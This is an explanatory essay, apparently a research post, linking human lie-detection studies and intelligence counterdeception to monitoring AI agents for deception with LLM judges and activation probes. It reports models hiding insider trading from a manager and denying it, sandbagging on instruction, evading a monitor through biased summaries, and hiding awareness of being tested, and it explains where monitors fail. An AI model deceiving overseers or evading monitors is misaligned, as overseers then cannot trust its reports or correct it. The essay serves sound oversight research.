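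*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements, half of them lies, and each statement lasted just under a minute. On average, people judged 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57.

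People also leaned towards belief, accepting 61% of the truths but catching only 47% of the lies. In studies where people caught more of the lies, they tended to doubt more of the truths. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the studies differed mainly in how readily people called something a lie, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. A few groups scored around 70%, but mostly in small studies, where luck has more effect.

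Police officers, judges and other professionals were no better at detecting lies than other people when both groups judged the same statements. Across all the studies, professionals believed 52% of what they heard and other people believed 56%, so experience may have made professionals slightly more suspicious.

One explanation is that people look for the wrong signs. Many expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact, but honest people may do the same when they fear nobody will believe them. When people watched silent video, they believed 54% of speakers who had no particular reason to persuade them and 47% of those who did. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared this explanation with another, that liars and honest people behave too much alike for anyone to tell them apart, and found more support for the second. If they are right, teaching people better signs will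 achieve little.

### Why the share of lies matters

The communication researcher Timothy Levine uses truth-default theory to explain why people tend to believe others. According to his *Deception and Deception Detection*, people assume that others are honest until something prompts them to doubt it. This usually serves them well, because most of what people say is honest, but it leaves them open to an occasional lie.

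Laboratory tests may overstate how alert people are, because asking someone to judge a statement's honesty brings lying to mind. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) points out that psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect it, so they detect close to 0% of these lies.

Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival theory in which people who lack good evidence guess that a speaker is honest because most people are, not because they have a fixed presumption of honesty. On this theory, someone who learned that most speakers were lying should start guessing "lie".

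A judge's accuracy depends on how many of the statements in the test are lies. In Levine and Hee Sun Park's formula, accuracy equals the score on truths times the share of truths, plus the score on lies times the share of lies. With the average scores of 61% on truths and 47% on lies, people would be right 60% of the time if one statement in ten were a lie, but only 48% of the time if nine in ten were, even though their ability to tell truths from lies would be the same.

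Levine thinks people beat chance at detecting lies because a few liars are very bad at lying. Suppose one liar in eight is obvious to everyone, and judges believe 61% of the remaining speakers whether or not they are lying. The judges would then get 61% of truths and 47% of lies right, which matches the averages. They would already be catching all the obvious liars, so more suspicion would only make them doubt more of the people they couldn't read.

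### What happens when people become suspicious

In 1984 Toris and DePaulo tested the effect of suspicion in simulated job interviews, where some applicants lied and some interviewers had been warned about dishonesty. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) lists this among several experiments in which suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy.

In a 1990 study of 107 unmarried couples, McCornack and Levine found that, under some conditions, raising people's suspicion made them substantially better at detecting their partners' deception. They thought people might trust a partner too much to notice a lie, and that moderate suspicion might work best because it would overcome this trust without making everything look like a lie.

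Levine reinterpreted this result about a decade later, when Park had the idea of scoring truths and lies separately. Suspicious people were better at catching lies but worse at recognising truths. In a test with equal numbers of each, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Levine and Rachel Kim compared the two ideas in 2011. They induced three levels of suspicion among 91 people, who then watched interviews in which the speakers denied cheating. If moderate suspicion were best, overall accuracy should have peaked at the middle level. The results fitted opposing effects better. With only 91 people spread over three levels, though, a slight advantage for moderate suspicion would have been easy to miss. An earlier study by Levine, Park and McCornack had found that people recognised truths best when they were moderately suspicious, so the idea that moderate suspicion is best may be partly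 right.

The opposing effects matter more when lies are rare. Suppose a warning makes an average judge catch 60% of lies instead of 47%, without making the judge any better at telling lies from truths. The judge will then recognise only about 48% of truths.

| Judge | Correct if 10% are lies | Correct if 50% are lies | Correct if 90% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 60% | 54% | 48% |
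| Same judge after a warning | 49% | 54% | 59% |

If 10 of 100 statements are lies, the warned judge catches about one more lie but wrongly doubts about 12 more truths. An experiment with half lies and half truths would hide this drawback.

Stel and colleagues found a stronger effect. They asked 93 students to watch eight videos, some while squinting, which was meant to make them distrustful, and others with their eyes wide open. The squinters rated honest speakers as more deceitful than liars, and this effect was even stronger in a second study. Stel and colleagues thought that distrust made people rely more on false beliefs about how liars behave.

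Levine doubted this because the signs people wrongly rely on, such as blinking and smiling, are mostly unrelated to whether someone is lying, so relying on them more should push accuracy towards 50%, not far below it. He suspected that the videos happened to include awkward honest people and smooth liars. Stel and van Dijk replied that the hundreds of studies behind the 54% average weren't a fair comparison because they hadn't deliberately made people distrustful. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the concern that the videos showed so few speakers. Squinting also makes it harder to see, which might affect people's judgements without changing their trust.

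In a 2010 study described by Stel and colleagues, Carter and Weber found that generally trusting people were better at detecting lies in job interviews, perhaps because distrustful people avoid situations where they could learn to spot lies. But *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* reports that a larger replication found no link between general trust and accuracy, although trusting people believed more of what they heard.

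### Investigators who see more guilt

In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) reviewed earlier studies and tested North American police investigators. They found that neither training nor experience made people better at telling lies from truth, but both seemed to make them more likely to answer "deceit", which they called investigator bias.

The test used recordings from an earlier experiment, in which people committed one of four mock crimes and then denied it in an interview. Some observers in that experiment had learned the Reid technique, a police method that includes reading a suspect's behaviour for signs of lying (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005). The trained observers were less accurate and more confident than untrained ones. Experienced detectives who watched the recordings were about as accurate as students, but they were more confident and more often accused innocent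 people.

The comparison between detectives and students can't show that police work caused the bias, since suspicious people may be more likely to become detectives. The training experiment is better evidence of cause, although it tested students in a laboratory. The people detectives question are also more likely to be guilty than the people the general public meets, so a readiness to suspect guilt may suit detectives' work better than it suits the test.

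Investigators can also create the behaviour that confirms their suspicion. In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room*, neutral observers who listened to recordings of suspects thought they sounded more defensive and somewhat more guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt. An investigator who treats this defensiveness as new evidence is partly counting the original suspicion twice.

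### Hackers who expect decoys

In most lie-detection experiments, people judge a short statement. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses a test in which suspicion could affect a whole day's work. Professional red teamers, who attack computer networks to find their weaknesses, each tried to break into a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines.

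The experimenters added 50 decoys to the network for about half the participants. The decoys looked much like real machines when an attacker scanned the network, but any attempt to break into them failed. Some participants in each half read that the network might contain deception. The analysis covered 123 people in four groups.

| Group | People | Average number of successful attacks reported | People who downloaded valuable files |
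|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys or warning | 35 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Warning only | 28 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Decoys only | 30 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 2 |

The decoys clearly slowed the attackers down. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect on their progress. The warned group did worse on both measures in the table, but the groups were small and attackers varied a lot, so this could be chance. The two groups without decoys had almost the same number of detected attacks using EternalBlue, a well-known Windows weakness. The experiment doesn't establish that a false warning hinders attackers, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

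The warning did change how some people explained their difficulties. One participant, whose network had no decoys, wrote that it was "filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on false leads. Another thought there had been no break-in because the deception had worked. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspected that a false warning would work better on a real network, where old software and human mistakes would give attackers more oddities to misinterpret.

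When there were decoys, the warning didn't help attackers avoid them. Warned attackers set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes, versus 21 for unwarned ones, and aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues thought the warned attackers were hurrying to find the deception, and one participant admitted wasting a lot of time looking for it.

Only 11 of the 30 warned attackers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned ones. It is more likely that many of the warned attackers never got as far as trying to log in than that the warning helped them recognise and avoid the decoys. If they had been avoiding decoys, they should have had more time for the real machines, but they made fewer EternalBlue attacks on those too.

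Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also dismissed several real machines as fake. The participant had received the warning and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy). One would expect someone with a lower threshold for calling a machine fake to catch more decoys and also reject more real machines.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues concluded that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that decoys work. The two groups with decoys differed little in successful attacks or stolen files, and the paper omits comparisons that weren't statistically significant. The attackers also had only one day, although more than half said their usual jobs took at least a week. With more time, a warning might have helped them work out which machines were fake.

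The warning may also have affected people's mood. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that participants who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration. But this belief was not assigned, so some participants may have started to suspect deception because they were already struggling.

### What does improve accuracy

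Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. When researchers asked people how they had discovered lies, most described physical evidence, something they had heard from someone else, or a confession. Bond and DePaulo note that discovering a lie often took days, weeks or months. In most experiments, people can't discover lies in these ways because they must decide at once and have nothing to check.

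Levine argues that people detect lies much better when they can compare what someone says with facts they already know or can find out. Knowing the situation also helps a listener judge whether the story is plausible and whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Neither method depends on whether the speaker seems nervous.

Questions can help if liars and honest people would answer them differently. Suppose a detective has a receipt showing that a suspect's car was parked near a burglary. If the detective reveals it immediately, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for being there. If the detective first asks where the suspect went that day, an innocent person will probably mention the visit, while a guilty one who doesn't know about the receipt may deny having been there.

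The questions an interviewer asks can greatly affect how well observers detect lies. Levine (2023), in *Deception detection and question effects*, had 81 South Korean students judge interviews with Americans. Their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 65%, depending on the kind of question. But more aggressive questions aren't necessarily better. When researchers compared accusatory, non-accusatory and trick questions in interviews about cheating, observers' accuracy differed little.

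Asking questions without a good plan can backfire. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers who hear someone question a speaker are more likely to believe the answer but no better at telling whether it is true. A suspicious interviewer might therefore reassure observers without learning anything useful.

Suspicion can still be useful if it makes someone look for evidence, as it did with Ames's finances. Stel and colleagues distinguish suspicion, in which people are unsure about someone's motives, from distrust, in which they already expect the worst. Suspicious people are more willing to seek further information. Most experiments don't let them do this, so the results probably understate the benefits of suspicion.

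### How far the experiments support Heuer

The experiments support Heuer's view that alertness makes people more sceptical but no more discerning, at least when they must judge from a speaker's manner. Suspicion makes them reject more lies but also more truths, and they become little or no better at telling the two apart. The decoy experiment suggests that experts can have the same problem in a more realistic task.

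These studies largely don't test Heuer's further claim that people alert to deception will reject mainly the evidence that contradicts their preconceptions, because someone watching a stranger deny cheating has no long-held theory about that stranger to protect. To test it, researchers would need to give people a belief, warn only some of them about deception, and see whether the warned people became more selective about which evidence they doubted.

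The experiments provide even less evidence on whether a deceiver can exploit suspicion. In most of them, the speakers lied or told the truth without knowing whether the eventual judge would be suspicious, so they could not adapt. Interviews are a better test because the speaker can react. In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues made some interviewers suspicious while interviewees lied or told the truth, and found that people could perceive the suspicion. A liar who notices it might become more careful or switch to the truth, but noticing suspicion isn't enough to exploit it.

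The decoy experiment comes closest to deliberate exploitation, because the defenders tried to use the attackers' expectations against them. But a defender would have trouble predicting how attackers would respond. *Cyber expert feedback* surveyed experts about deception in computer networks. Some said they would attack more if they thought they had encountered deception, while others said they would attack less.

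## What happens when an AI monitor expects deception?

A developer can make an AI monitor more suspicious by adding a sentence to its instructions or by lowering the score at which it raises an alarm. Either change takes minutes and affects every transcript the monitor reads. When psychologists made people more suspicious, those people mostly made more accusations, and their judgement improved little or not at all. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models.

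### How AI monitors work

The most common kind of monitor is a language model that reads an agent's transcript and returns a verdict or a score. Its instructions may include a warning that the agent could be lying.

A probe reads a model's internal activity instead. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers find the weights by comparing activations from examples they have labelled honest or deceptive. They can't instruct a probe to expect lying, so how easily it raises an alarm depends on those examples and on the score set as the threshold.

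*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that trains one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

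### How well language models judge lies

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, judged whether people were lying. Its judgments depended heavily on the topic. When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of them truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. When people denied cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying.

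In one of the experiments, the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account from Michigan State University. If its scores for truths and lies followed equally wide bell curves, its AUROC would be about 0.56, roughly the same as the average person's. The model would then be about as good as people at telling lies from truths, though it was far more suspicious.

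The share of lies in a test affects accuracy even more for a judge this suspicious than for the average person. The judge would be right 79% of the time if nine statements in ten were lies, 53% if half were, and 26% if one in ten were. Markowitz and Levine saw this effect in a set of interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. When they used a realistic share of liars, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%, worse than random guessing.

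### What makes a language model more suspicious

Earlier models had the opposite bias. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that language models judged 67% to 99% of messages to be true, depending on the prompt, compared with 59% to 64% for people. A prompt meant to arouse suspicion made little difference, and the models still judged most messages to be true after the researchers told them how many were lies. In the 2025 experiments, asking Gemini to judge as an FBI agent instead of an undergraduate didn't meaningfully change its accuracy or bias.

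Telling a model how liars behave has a much larger effect. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models 700 written statements, 416 honest and 284 deceptive, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews about cheating. Each model judged every statement under seven theories of deception, both with and without passages from the theory's main works. The passages barely changed accuracy, but the choice of theory greatly changed how suspicious the models were. The table shows five of the seven theories.

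| What the theory says about lying | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars avoid details that someone could check | 39% | 78% | 59% |
| Honest accounts have more details and complications | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Liars' emotions leak out | 58% | 47% | 52% |
| Liars distort or leave out information | 68% | 31% | 49% |
| Most people are honest (truth-default theory) | 89% | 13% | 51% |

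Across the seven theories, the models believed between 32% and 88% of statements, but their accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%. Markowitz and Levine concluded that a theory mostly gave the models a rule for what to answer when they lacked good evidence.

Even the small differences in accuracy are partly misleading. Because 59% of the statements were honest, a judge who believed everything would have been slightly more accurate than the models were under any of the theories. Truth-default theory had the second-highest accuracy, 58%, mainly because it led the models to believe nearly everyone. It barely helped them tell lies from truths, as the last column shows. The first two theories in the table were about equally good for telling lies from truths, both with an AUROC of roughly 0.64, but the first made the models much more suspicious.

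The subject of a statement also affected the models' judgments. Under one theory, without the extra passages, the models judged 92% of hotel reviews truthful, although half were fake. In one set of interviews about cheating, they judged only 26% of the denials truthful, although 84% were honest. A denial of wrongdoing seems by itself to have made the models suspicious.

Advising the models to look for details that someone could check still helped them judge hotel reviews. They judged 72% correctly, compared with 57% under the theory that made them believe nearly every review. Half the reviews were honest and half were fake, so the higher accuracy meant the models were better at telling them apart. The same advice did not help them tell lies from truths in that set of cheating interviews, where they caught 75% of the lies but also wrongly doubted 76% of the truths.

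None of these experiments tests whether a deceiver can exploit a suspicious monitor. As in most of the experiments on people, the speakers couldn't adapt to the judge. A proper test would let the deceiver find out how suspicious the monitor was and change its behaviour in response, then check whether a more suspicious monitor did worse.

### Why monitors of agents can do better

The monitors that METR tested on transcripts of AI agents did far better than these judges, with AUROCs above 0.9. This is probably partly because a transcript contains more than the agent's own account. If an agent reports that its program passed every test, but the transcript shows that it never ran the tests, the monitor can detect the contradiction without relying on verbal signs of lying. Levine similarly argues that people catch more lies when they can compare a story with known facts.

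The experiments on human statements are therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will do when it can see an agent's actions. They are more relevant when the monitor can see only what the agent says, for example when an agent explains why it chose one plan over another. Even then, they are an imperfect guide, because AI systems may lie differently from people, and none of the models tested was among the strongest available by late 2026.

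### Finding deception in a model's activations

A probe might help when nothing in the transcript contradicts a lie. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built one for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then inserted the same true statement as its answer in both cases. The probe learned to recognise the difference that the instruction made to the model's activations, without any actual lies in its training examples.

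They then tested it on responses that Llama wrote itself.

| Test | Deceptive behaviour | Honest responses | Deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Lying in character when a lie would help | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading report | Hiding the use of inside information from a manager | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading follow-up | Denying it when the manager asks | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
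| Sandbagging | Following an instruction to get dangerous questions wrong | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

All four AUROCs are close to a perfect 1, but the figure for the follow-up question is less certain because it is based on only 24 honest responses. Llama kept up the lie in 96% of cases.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold at which the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chats unrelated to deception. At that threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses, depending on the test. But when they used activations from two layers later in the network, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive responses in the two insider trading tests, although it could still separate them fairly well from honest ones.

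### Honest answers that set off the alarm

The probe also scored honest answers in these tests much higher than ordinary chats, often high enough to set off the alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought the probe was probably responding partly to whether the situation involved deception, not only to whether the model was deceiving anyone.

A probe can have this problem and still get an excellent AUROC. Suppose ordinary chats score about 1, honest answers about insider trading score about 5, and lies about it score about 8. If the probe flags anything above 3, it will flag every lie and no ordinary chats, but it will also flag every honest answer about insider trading. Its AUROC for telling lies from those honest answers will still be almost perfect.

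An agent that told its manager it had used inside information might therefore set off the same alarm as one that hid it. The language models made a similar mistake when they doubted most of the honest people who denied cheating. Both mistakes involve treating a situation in which someone might lie as if it were a lie.

A developer could raise the threshold for such situations. In the example, a threshold of 6.5 would separate the lies from the honest answers. But the developer would first have to recognise the situation and collect enough honest answers to set a suitable threshold. That is difficult for kinds of deception that nobody has seen before.

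### Do the tests contain real deception?

Testing a detector requires examples that researchers know are honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field doesn't yet have the examples it needs. They focus on strategic deception rather than habits that happen to mislead. Chughtai also worked on the probe study, so this is partly a criticism of his own research.

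It can be hard to tell a strategy from a habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be trying to fool its owner or may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. A poker bluff is more clearly a strategy, because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe.

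Smith and colleagues describe an example in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been deliberately hiding its reasons, or it might only have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.

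A model with a fixed habit may happen to benefit from a monitor's suspicion, but it won't change its behavior as that suspicion rises or falls. Only a model that adjusts to the suspicion, more like the poker player, could exploit it deliberately.

Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In MASK, a test of honesty in language models, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the US president whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel and even described its own posture. It may have been playing a part, like an actor who lies on stage without trying to deceive the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They have the same doubt about the insider trading tests, in which the model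 plays a trading bot called Alpha.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini did believe it was Qwen, it wasn't lying when it said so. A detector would then be right to raise no alarm, but a test that labelled the answer deceptive would count the detector's silence as a miss.

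Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using only cases where the model writes down its intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues thought this was sound for the models of 2025. But a detector tested only on such cases might be recognising the written intention, and could fail when a model deceives without writing it down. Researchers can also look for statements the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. These are easier to produce, but researchers still have to work out what the model believes and whether it is playing a role.

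The probe's high scores therefore show only that it could separate responses labelled deceptive from those labelled honest, based on GPT-4o's judgments or, in one test, Llama's own written reasoning. They don't establish that it would catch an AI system lying for its own purposes. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple examples might also work on more serious deception, but nobody can check this without realistic examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that anyone who read the full transcripts could usually see Llama's deception, and they considered the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

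### A hundred lies in a million transcripts

Even a detector that worked as well on real deception as the probe did in these tests would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive, and its monitor catches 95% of the deceptive ones and flags 1% of the honest ones. The monitor will raise 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct.

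The monitor is still useful. It reduces the search from a million transcripts to about 10,000, and a flagged transcript is about 94 times as likely to be deceptive as one chosen at random. If each transcript takes five minutes to review, the alerts would take about 840 hours and the full set more than 80,000. But a manager who assumed that any flagged agent was probably lying, because the monitor catches 95% of lies, would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

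The company could respond to fears of deception by lowering the threshold, or it could add a second check to the transcripts already flagged.

| Method | Deceptive transcripts flagged (of 100) | Honest transcripts flagged (of 999,900) | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Lower threshold | 98 | about 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Original threshold and a second, independent check | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

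If the scores follow bell curves of the same width, catching three more deceptive transcripts means flagging about 20,000 more honest ones. A second, equally accurate check would lose about five deceptive transcripts but remove 99% of the false alarms.

The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors that are both suspicious of any conversation about insider trading will flag many of the same honest transcripts, and a second monitor that always gives the same verdict as the first adds nothing.

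Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real search on this scale, though for unauthorised access to outside systems rather than deception. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

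The first stage looked for physical traces of a connection, which did not require judging whether Claude seemed honest. Finding the known incidents again was a good sign, but it couldn't show how many less obvious ones the search had missed. Anthropic's earlier search had missed the fourth incident because it left out some transcripts with internet access. A more suspicious monitor wouldn't have helped, because it would never have seen those transcripts.

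People must also decide how much to trust the alerts, and the evidence on how they do so is mixed. *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* (Neuroscience News) describes an experiment in which people were much more likely to accuse someone of lying if an AI had done so first. But *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people trusted an AI less when it was more certain that someone was lying, and that this reduced accuracy. Both experiments concerned lies told by people, so professional reviewers of AI transcripts may behave differently.

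### Monitoring in late 2026

Developers are relying on monitors more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its monitoring to most of its remaining internal use of advanced agents. Meanwhile, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

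One of those properties is that models write down much of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, monitors that read a model's words will have less reasoning to check, and researchers will have fewer written statements of intent to use as labels when they test a probe.

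Lindsey's team at Anthropic had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. It now gives more attention to research that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations. Some monitors at Anthropic are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift towards practical work at Google DeepMind.

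Outside reviewers have also questioned how much Anthropic's monitoring can establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

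The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The absence of an alarm should be less reassuring when the monitor is weaker. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor would catch a deceptive model 95% of the time, the absence of an alarm should lower that chance to about 0.6%. If it would catch one only half the time, the chance should fall only to about 5%.

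## What does counterdeception doctrine advise, and does it work?

AI developers are fairly new to the problem of judging a source that may be lying. Intelligence agencies have worked on it for decades under the name of counterdeception, the methods a target uses to detect deception and limit its harm. But in *Deception Recognition*, a paper for the US Naval War College, McPherson (2010) complained that officers could find plenty of guidance on planning a deception and much less on recognising one.

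### Why the usual remedies disappoint

Heuer examined three common proposals and had doubts about all of them. One was to collect more intelligence. The United States had greatly improved its technical collection, which answered narrow questions accurately but did little to improve estimates of a foreign government's intentions. Heuer also cited research in which extra information generally made people more confident but no more accurate, because they fitted it into the view they already held.

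The psychologist Paul Slovic asked eight experienced horse-racing handicappers to predict races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. They picked the winner about 17% of the time however much information they had, but their confidence rose from about 19% to more than 30%.

Heuer accepted that new information helps if it is diagnostic, meaning that it is much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. But he didn't expect better collection to bring in much diagnostic information.

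He also doubted that more alertness would help, because an alert analyst with no better evidence tends to dismiss whatever contradicts what they already believe.

The remaining proposal, from Ben-Zvi's study of surprise attacks, was to give more weight to tactical indicators, such as reports of troop movements, and less to broad assumptions about the enemy. Heuer warned that this would cause more false alarms. He also pointed out that in any single case an analyst can't know beforehand whether to change an estimate or stick with it.

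Ben-Zvi's five cases all ended in an attack, so a rule of always believing the indicators would have been right in all of them. But suppose alarming indicators appear in 40 crises, and ten of those end in an attack. The same rule would catch all ten attacks but also raise 30 false alarms, which a historian who studied only the attacks would miss.

### What Heuer proposed instead

Heuer wanted analysts to write down several rival explanations and work out what evidence each would produce. Experiments had shown that people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities. Analysts also tend to ask only whether a new report fits the explanation they favour. A report that fits all the explanations equally well is no reason to prefer any of them.

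Heuer's second proposal was to pay attention to missing evidence. In a 1978 experiment, researchers gave people a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, but left some branches out of one group's copy. Even experts largely overlooked the gaps, which should have been easy to spot, and their judgements suffered. Heuer advised analysts to ask what signs an enemy plan would produce, how likely they would be to see those signs, and what to conclude if they saw none.

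The middle question matters most. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack, and that an army would move its field hospitals forward if, and only if, it were about to attack. If satellites would spot the moved hospitals 80% of the time, seeing none should lower the chance of an attack to 17%. If cloud cuts that detection rate to 10%, the chance of an attack should fall only to 47%. *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) found that including such negative evidence improved performance in a mathematical model of deception. That supports the logic of Heuer's advice, though it doesn't show that human analysts can follow it.

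Heuer also suggested a counterdeception staff for questions too large for one person, such as whether the Soviet Union had misled the United States about its missiles during arms control talks. One analyst could hardly make the best possible case both for and against deception, so the staff might make the case for it. Heuer warned that the staff should not become an elite, or a devil's advocate that routinely argues for deception.

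His own reasoning suggests that this would be hard to avoid. He thought people in a watch office overestimate the chance of whatever they are watching for, and a counterdeception staff would be watching for deception. He was encouraged by the example of counterintelligence staffs on the collection side of intelligence agencies, but Angleton had run such a staff.

McPherson wanted trained counterdeception teams to advise military commanders, and argued that such teams might have prevented the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told his interrogator that United Nations inspectors had destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s and that Iraq had dismantled the rest. He said he had kept this secret to deter Iran. A good team might have considered that he was bluffing about having weapons. But in 2002 the White House was already accusing Iraq of hiding weapons, in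 a paper called *A Decade of Deception and Defiance*. A team told to look for Iraqi deception could easily have looked for hidden weapons rather than a bluff.

### Five ways to judge a suspected plant

Heuer knew from experience how divisive these judgements can be. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, published in a CIA journal, he feared in 1975 that his position in the Nosenko affair would block his career in operations. By 1987 he thought that Nosenko was genuine. In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, published in the same journal that year, he described five approaches to the case and argued that analysts should use all of them because each has serious weaknesses.

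An analyst using the motive approach asks whether the adversary had a reason to deceive. The KGB had several possible reasons to send a false defector, including hiding any connection with Oswald and drawing attention away from Golitsyn's leads. A motive makes deception worth investigating, but finding one proves very little because rival intelligence services nearly always have one.

Another approach is to look for anomalies and inconsistencies in the source's story. Nosenko's had plenty, including a false rank, and they did much to convince his accusers that he was a plant. But genuine defectors also forget things, boast and get mistranslated. An analyst needs to know how many oddities to expect in a genuine defector's story, and a well-rehearsed plant's story might contain fewer.

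In the litmus test, the analyst compares the suspect with a source who is already trusted. This can settle a case if the trusted source really is reliable and knows the facts. Nosenko failed when Angleton compared him with Golitsyn, but passed when he was compared with other Soviet sources. Choosing the wrong standard does a lot of damage because the analyst then misjudges everyone compared with it.

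One way to test for deception is to add up what the adversary would have given away to make it believable. Nosenko exposed Vassall and supplied information on about 2,000 KGB officers. That is a lot to give away for a deception, which strongly suggested that he was genuine. But only the KGB knew what the information was worth. A believer in the plot could argue that Vassall was already in danger from Golitsyn's leads, or that the KGB would sacrifice almost anything to protect a mole at the top of the CIA.

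In the predictive test, the analyst says what should happen next under each explanation, then waits to see. If the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect its moles, years of searching should have turned up some of them. The search found only Orlov, who had left the CIA before it began. This favoured Nosenko, as did later Soviet sources who said he was genuine. The test is slow, and it works only if people commit to a prediction. Those who believed Nosenko was a plant avoided doing so by treating each new source who vouched for him as another plant.

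Some of the results are much stronger evidence than others, so it would be a mistake to count how many approaches point each way. Suppose a plant would be twice as likely as a genuine defector to have so many anomalies in his story, but a genuine defector would be ten times as likely as a plant to give away so many secrets. If the two findings are independent, together they favour a genuine defector by five to one.

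### Analysis of competing hypotheses

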